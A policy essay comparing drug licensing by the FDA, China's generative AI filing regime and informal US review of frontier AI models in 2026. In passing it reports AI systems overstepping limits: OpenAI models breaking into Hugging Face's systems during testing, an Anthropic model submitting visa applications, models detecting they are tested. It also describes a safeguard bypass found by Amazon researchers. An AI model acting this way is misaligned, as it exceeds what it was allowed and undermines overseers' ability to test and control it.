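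Companies run these trials and the agency reviews the full reports, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. The review requires doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists who can tell when a trial's design has made a drug look better than it is. In Hood's terms, the agency uses authority to get companies to produce the evidence and organisation to interpret it.

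Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 participants will have it. Companies must therefore report harms after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can require further studies, add warnings or seek the drug's removal. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and cites an American figure of 16 out of 548 (2.9%).

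### Fees and faster reviews

By the late 1980s the average review took 29 months, according to the *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* (2023) from ASPE, the US health department's policy office. Companies lost sales while patients waited for medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend them on reviewers. In exchange, the agency promised to decide 90% of applications by a deadline.

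Drug companies now pay for most of the FDA's drug review. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million from Congress on it, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, so fees covered 77% of a programme with 5,153 full-time staff. A company's application fee doesn't buy it an approval, since the fee is due on submission, the agency pools the money, and it aims to collect four-fifths of all fees from annual charges on drugs already approved. The companies have influence as a group, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with them before each renewal.

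Reviews did get much faster. ITIF, a think tank that supports the fees, says in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) that the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current median at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. It also says that about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States, whereas in 1992 about 70% were approved first elsewhere.

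The Chamber gives the fees too much credit for all of this, since the deadlines arrived at the same time. Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* notes that there was little evidence before 1992 that the agency's budget affected its speed. Perhaps the deadlines did as much as the extra reviewers. Today's medians of 12 and 8 months equal the 10- and 6-month goals plus the 60 days the FDA takes to decide whether an application is complete, which suggests many decisions still come close to the deadline.

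### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether those last-minute decisions were worse. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* summarises their results for 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning they left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The rate for the other 216 was 3%.

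The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter corrected some errors while pointing to others in the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the new rates as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or roughly 13 drugs and 11. These counts are small, but the difference in rates remained after the corrections.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950 and the safety of a more recent set of 337. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. There was no such peak before 1992. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning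 and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably also difficult to review, and the analysis allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review and so bunch up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers under pressure cut short the final stage, when they settle the label's warnings and plan how to manage risks. A missed deadline is visible at once and puts funding at risk, while a poor decision may take years to show.

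None of this proves that a particular drug needed two more months, as Carpenter said in 2008. Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, insisted that the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. If the lower rate had applied to the 88 drugs, about nine fewer would have had severe problems over roughly twelve years. That harm is real, but it does not obviously outweigh the benefit of getting hundreds of drugs to patients sooner. Carpenter proposed relying less on deadlines and hiring many more reviewers.

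### Selling on early evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has also had a formal process, called accelerated approval, for approving drugs for serious diseases before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or better. A company can rely on an early sign such as tumour shrinkage, but must confirm the benefit later.

Once the drug is on sale, however, the company has much less reason to hurry. The US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and for 35 of those, the planned completion date had passed. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and it stayed on the market until 2023.

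A regulator's power to keep a product off the market is much stronger than its power to remove one already on sale. A drug on the market has patients and doctors who believe in it, and its maker has revenue to spend on lawyers. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, so that more of the work happens while the company still needs the agency's approval.

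### Lives lost to delay and lives saved by caution

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half without making them better on average. Critics replied that the number had been falling before 1962 and that other countries saw declines too. The FDA later identified about a thousand ineffective products, which suggests that some of the missing drugs would have been ineffective too.

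In 2005, Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure the benefits and harms of faster drug reviews in the user-fee years. They estimated that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, so the comparison probably makes speed look somewhat better than it was. Still, the gap is wide, which supports paying for more reviewers. It is weak evidence about dropping approval, since companies had to meet the same legal standard of evidence before and after 1992.

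Claims that slow drug reviews killed patients need checking case by case. The FDA approved AZT, the first HIV treatment, in 1987, less than four months after the application, yet RAPS's *Yale Experts Urge Reforming Not Gutting PDUFA* cites researchers who say that HIV treatments languished under review for years before user fees.

Even so, critics are right that officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one. They may have to explain a harmful approval to Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it existed. Licensing also favours companies that can afford to produce the evidence. But it can prevent harm that no later fine would undo, and it gives honest companies a way to show that their products are better. Whether licensing is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the required tests measure something that matters.

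### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice covers nearly every chatbot. Officials test the service and can refuse it, so the filing works much like a licence, even though the word suggests a notification.

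A company first assesses its own service. It then sends its assessment report, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials try out the service and pass the application to the national office, which reviews it again.

The requirements are unusually specific. A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. Companies must check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when they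 test the model on 1,000 of these, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to build a model that refuses nearly everything. But the test is poor at detecting rare, serious failures. A model that gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 questions without giving one.

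By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 302 at the end of 2024. It grew by about two a day over the last four months, from the 988 listed in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Another 955 applications had used registration, a lighter local process for products that call on a model that has already completed filing. Makers of generic drugs in the United States can similarly rely on the original company's trials.

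### Did filing slow Chinese developers?

The regulator doesn't publish how long filings take or how many it rejects. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the public until 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of companies. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

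The wait can be longer for a foreign company. Apple launched its AI service in the United States in October 2024 but completed filing for tablets and laptops in China only in November 2026, according to a headline listed by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator was holding up Apple's joint application with Alibaba because of the trade dispute with the United States. If so, the delay had little to do with what the model might output. Any government with the power to approve products can use that power to bargain over other matters.

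The regime evidently delayed some launches in 2023, but there is little sign that it held back the underlying research. DeepSeek released V3 sixteen months after the rules took effect, and the obstacle its founder complained about was the American chip ban. The Measures exempt research and products that companies don't offer to the public in China, so engineers can keep working while lawyers prepare a filing. Chinese companies also faced little competition at home from ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer there, so a few months' delay did them less harm. The evidence is incomplete, though, since no count includes start-ups that gave up because of the filing rules.

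The exemptions that protect research also exempt much of what worries people about frontier models. A company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. Under the 2024 document, providers should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for these risks. The required tests mainly cover a chatbot's answers to the public.

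They may also lose track of the product. In September and October 2026 the regulator listed 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. With more than a thousand services on the list, it is very unlikely that only one had updated its model. Either most updates don't require a new entry, or companies aren't reporting them.

### Could officials approve a frontier model like a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell conclude that a simple copy of drug regulation would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely the harms are.

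A drug is a fixed molecule, and a company that changes it has a new drug. But a developer can alter a model's behaviour overnight with further training, new instructions or access to new tools, and its customers can then alter it again. The FDA has some experience with this problem, having cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). It can approve a plan for future changes to such a device in advance, so that only changes outside the plan need a new application. This would help with routine updates to a frontier model, but less with a change whose effects surprise the developer.

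Deciding what a developer must prove about a model is harder. A cancer trial can measure survival, but a general-purpose model has no single use and no agreed measure of success. Regulators could test only for a few severe dangers, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, instead of certifying it as safe in general. They could also start with poor tests and improve them, since an approval rule can itself lead to better tests. Controlled trials for drugs were still developing in 1962, and they became the normal standard partly because the law demanded them. However, AI models will change while regulators learn to test them, whereas human biology stayed the same while the FDA learned. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

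Timing is the most serious difficulty, because an AI model can do harm before it is released, unlike a pill in a warehouse. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, so a check before release would have come too late. *Certified Safe* proposes one approval before a large training run and another before deployment, which resembles the FDA's rule that companies need permission to begin human trials. The thalidomide tablets given to American doctors show why drug regulators needed the earlier check too. But before training, officials can examine only the company's plans and security, because the model doesn't exist yet.

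The case for approval before release is stronger for AI models because they can be copied. Once a model's weights are on thousands of computers around the world, nobody can recall them the way the FDA can recall pills. For an openly released model, a refusal may have much effect only before release.

A government would also have to staff the work. Even with more than 5,000 people, the FDA allows ten months for a standard review, and in that time a frontier developer may replace the model being reviewed. A faster process would need either many reviewers who already knew the developer's earlier models or a narrower set of tests. *Certified Safe* favours approval regulation but wants governments to prepare for it first, which seems right. Without capable reviewers, a licensing law would lead either to long delays or to approvals without proper scrutiny. Compliance costs matter less for AI than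 for drugs, provided the rule covers only the largest developers, which already spend far more on training than most tests would cost.

### What approval changed

The need for approval makes American drug companies spend years on trials they might otherwise skip or run badly, and they abandon most candidates along the way. Approval has also led Chinese AI companies to filter training data, block keywords and teach models to refuse political questions, which is roughly what the Cyberspace Administration wanted. This is evidence that licensing can shape a fast-moving AI industry, but not that it can make frontier models safe, because China's tests mostly had other aims.

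The FDA also learns far more than the Chinese regulator. Its reviewers decide using trials that often would not exist without the law. Chinese officials learn from the filings which public services exist, who runs them and which model each one uses, which makes it easier to order a particular company to fix or withdraw a service. They learn much less about how people could misuse the most capable models.

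China has been quicker to write rules, issuing a binding measure within nine months of ChatGPT's release and detailed tests six months later. In the United States, Congress first required drugs to be safe, took 24 years to require that they also be effective, and took another 30 to address slow reviews. The FDA has still kept up with new drugs reasonably well between acts of Congress, because the law requires "substantial evidence" and lets the agency's scientists decide what that means for a new kind of treatment. This flexibility depends on the FDA keeping those scientists. In 2025 the US health department cut about 3,500 FDA posts. It said that drug reviewers would keep their jobs, but reviewers rely on the colleagues who handle their data, policy and meetings with companies.

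## The United States review of frontier models in 2026

American law doesn't let federal officials keep an AI model off the market until its maker proves it safe, as the FDA can with a drug. President Trump revoked even the 2023 reporting duties on his first day back in office. Yet between June and December 2026, his officials forced one company to withdraw its two best models, persuaded another to delay a launch, and examined other models before release. They relied mostly on requests and technical staff, and once on export law.

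The administration's attitude changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with frontier developers that let CAISI, its AI testing centre, test only the models the developers chose to share.

### A cancelled signing and a voluntary order

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. According to a leaked draft, the order would let developers volunteer to show the government new models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their flights. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI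 adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly said some in the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that dropping the order made heavy-handed regulation more likely. Officials would still deal with the companies, but privately and case by case, and in an emergency the White House would have to improvise a response under political pressure. They accepted that the draft had drawbacks. A company that waited 90 days would release its model later than one that didn't, and the testers might not keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

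Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compares the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The revision shortened the window from 90 days to 30 (some industry officials had wanted 14) and gave the Commerce Secretary a say.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gives the main technical role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems. The agency's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run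 power grids. The developer can choose these partners together with the government. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

In Hood's terms, this part of the order relies on nodality and organisation. Companies volunteer because they want to learn what the government knows and stay on good terms with it, and the NSA has staff who can assess how dangerous a model's hacking capabilities are.

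The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provided no new money and left gaps if a major developer declined to take part. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

To reassure the industry, the drafters added that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

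### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations working on cyberdefence could use it.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and a wilful breach of export law carries up to 20 years in prison. The directive plainly relied on the state's authority and worked within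 hours.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration issued the order as a last resort against something close to a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

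Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but they are specific enough for a rival to repeat. The Commerce Department had not published its evidence. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable away from its users while the same abilities remained available in other models.

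Officials had reason to hurry. A company that knew Anthropic well had told them that the safeguards had failed, and a wrong guess could have helped attackers before anyone finished a careful study. But the NSA and CAISI could have assessed the report quickly, and the department didn't have to ask them. Its export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

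On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also offered the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. By the end of the 18-day dispute, the government had been offered considerably more than it asked for in the 2 June executive order, which only invited companies to share models.

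### How export law reaches software

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of software and "technology" as well as physical goods. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the rules treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a deemed export. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers.

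The best precedent for controlling software is encryption. Until 1996 the State Department listed strong encryption as a munition and consulted the NSA on export licences. Only weak versions were easy for American companies to export, so Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. The control also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

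Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint on speech. The court found the rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and did not provide for prompt review by a court.

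The decision is famous but has limited value as a precedent. The full court withdrew it to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a higher ruling. The judges had also limited their reasoning to source code that people read, and said they were not ruling on all software. Still, Lutnick's letter had all three faults that the judges criticised.

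The encryption rules dealt with copies of a program leaving the country. Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. They send questions to the company's servers and get answers, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the servers. Sending the weights abroad would fit the idea of an export quite easily, but answering a question fits much less well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

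The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use its access for distillation, so it may gradually acquire the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

The letter's scope was another weakness. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that breadth unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on its legal theory, so it can still threaten to impose them again.

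### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Shortly before the release of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that from 26 June the company sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

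CAISI tested the model in the meantime, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get access two days later, which made the total delay 13 days.

Formally, the government only made a request, backed by people who could test the model. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best products two weeks earlier. How much this influenced OpenAI is unclear, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic.

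The executive order had given agencies until 1 August to design a permanent process. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished it but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would ever see the framework.

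There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published list of hacking tests would show developers what to train for and attackers what to look for. That reason doesn't justify secrecy about who must wait, for how long, or how a company can object. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A start-up close to the frontier couldn't have found out whether the process applied to it.

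### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it also contained no penalties.

In October, a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told AI companies to report incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, as it is called, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the instruction to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. Although worded like a legal duty, the instruction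 was based on a voluntary accord.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

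These terms are easy to meet. Several of the six companies already had safety teams, and a company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditors may still matter. California's legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53, so this would be the first time that all six companies had outsiders checking their safety work by a common date, though each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

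The companies signed for several reasons that are hard to separate. They want to be consulted, they may prefer an accord to a statute, and most sell or hope to sell to the government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after a contract dispute, so all six knew that the government could use its purchasing against a supplier.

### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without a vote in Congress. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser turned critic, describes an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The White House rejects this description. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* described a "green light" for the model, an official answered that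 "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions.

The official is legally right, since no statute forbade OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But a company deciding whether to comply will also consider what happens if it refuses.

| Step | Power at work | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Nodality, and organisation to test the model | None in the order |
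| Export order of 12 June | Authority | Fines and prison |
| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | Nodality and organisation | None stated, but an export order was possible |
| September accord and its deadlines | Nodality, perhaps with treasure through federal contracts | None stated |
| Reported request to pause cryptography research | Nodality | None known |

In the only reported refusal, Anthropic declined a request and received a legal order soon afterwards, if Sacks's account is accurate. There may be other cases. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't name the models or its sources, and it is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement.

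The critics have the better argument about the most capable models, at least for June and July. The companies faced much of the delay and uncertainty of licensing without its usual protections. A drug company that applies to the FDA knows the legal standard, has a target date for the decision, and can appeal. The AI companies had no publicly known standard, target date, or appeal process.

This matters most to a company that officials dislike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, and at the time the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes deliberate persecution somewhat less likely. Even so, Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, and no published rule explains the difference. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could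 give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no good way to find out if it did.

The informal process was at least quick. OpenAI waited 13 days, whereas the FDA aims to complete a review in ten months. A company competing with Chinese developers might well prefer a short delay to the right to appeal.

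### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Officials have made requests about research as well as releases. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because China might steal the results, and it is unclear whether all of them complied. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

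The companies replied on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had since restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

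If the administration did ask for a pause, it seems to have got something the companies had their own reasons to give, since neither wanted thieves to take its findings or the public to panic. They would have lost more by stopping the research, because they test these abilities to learn what a model can do before releasing it. A pause would also be hard to verify, because only people inside a company know which problems its models are working on, whereas anyone can see whether GPT-5.6 is on sale.

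Nodality worked better for collecting and spreading information. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed mathematical discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). No law required the companies to disclose them. The NSA urged everyone to move quickly to newer methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and don't have these weaknesses. Eight large technology companies backed the call, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

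The warning also showed how easily a government can waste the public's attention. A separate statement the same day from the NSA and two other offices said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and by 5 December an official was telling reporters that "people don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, in *The world is not ending*).

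### Bills that would supply the authority

Almost everyone in this dispute says that Congress should write the rules, including Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days before the export order for a power to block dangerous models. At least five proposals were circulating by December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compared three of them: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Two others, a draft by Senate negotiators and one that Anthropic circulated in Congress, differ over who has to go to court.

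John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading the Senate talks on an AI bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had not published the text and were still arguing over who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on the tests.

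Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

In the Senate draft, the model stays off the market while the company sues, whereas under Anthropic's version it would stay on the market until officials had persuaded a judge. American drug law worked roughly this way before 1938, and officials lost the Banbar case under it. Judges would offer real protection against political favouritism, and it is fair for Anthropic to want that after June. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet. The flaws that Amazon's researchers found in Fable would probably not have met it, nor would the cryptographic weaknesses, which the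 companies say are no immediate threat. Most of the evidence officials would need is also inside the company, so a power to block models would be of little use unless officials could inspect as well.

The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which could mean losing California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Giving up the two state laws for the Senate draft would be worthwhile if federal testers could examine models directly, but not if Congress left the testing to auditors whom the companies choose.

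The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreign use of controlled technology over the internet, which is close to what Lutnick did in June. A company that can't sort its users by nationality has to switch a model off for everyone, so the act could give officials much of the power of a licensing law without any safety standard to guide how they use it. The Center for American Progress proposes a narrower power to impose temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn them.

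### Effects on releases, knowledge and speed

The review clearly changed what companies did. Anthropic withdrew two models for 18 days and strengthened a safeguard, and OpenAI delayed a launch and let officials vet its first customers. It is less certain that this made anyone safer. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the new classifier, which suggests that the order improved safeguards that were already good. The delay to GPT-5.6 gave testers and selected defenders a 13-day head start, and both its benefits and its drawbacks were modest.

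Federal officials learned much more from the review than California did from SB 53. They saw frontier models before the public did and heard about the cryptographic weaknesses early enough to warn people, which they could not have done without the companies' help. But the executive order covers only hacking ability and access shortly before release, so it gave officials no particular view of the OpenAI models that escaped into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July. Few people outside the executive branch received the information, and several senators had to write to the administration to ask what was in the framework.

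The administration went from a voluntary order to a compulsory one in ten days and finished the framework in about two months, faster than a legislature could have. It could do this because little of the process rested on new law. For the same reason, a later president could abandon the process as quickly as Trump abandoned Biden's.

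## Conditions on public money: gene-splicing research and federal AI contracts

Most of the companies that signed the September accord sell to the US government or would like to. A government can attach conditions to research grants, contracts and chip subsidies even when it has no power to regulate the recipients, and anyone who finds the conditions too strict can turn the money down. In Hood's terms this relies on treasure, so it should work best on people who depend on the money, as American biologists did in the 1970s. Frontier AI developers mostly don't depend on government money.

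### How research grants came to carry safety rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They called the result recombinant DNA, and the press called the method gene-splicing. Some biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread. In July 1974 a group of prominent researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

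The agreement bound nobody until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, made it a condition of funding. On 23 June 1976 its director, Donald Fredrickson, released guidelines that took effect the same day for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (National Institutes of Health, 1976). Congress had passed no law on the subject. A committee of federal agencies then agreed that its members would require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

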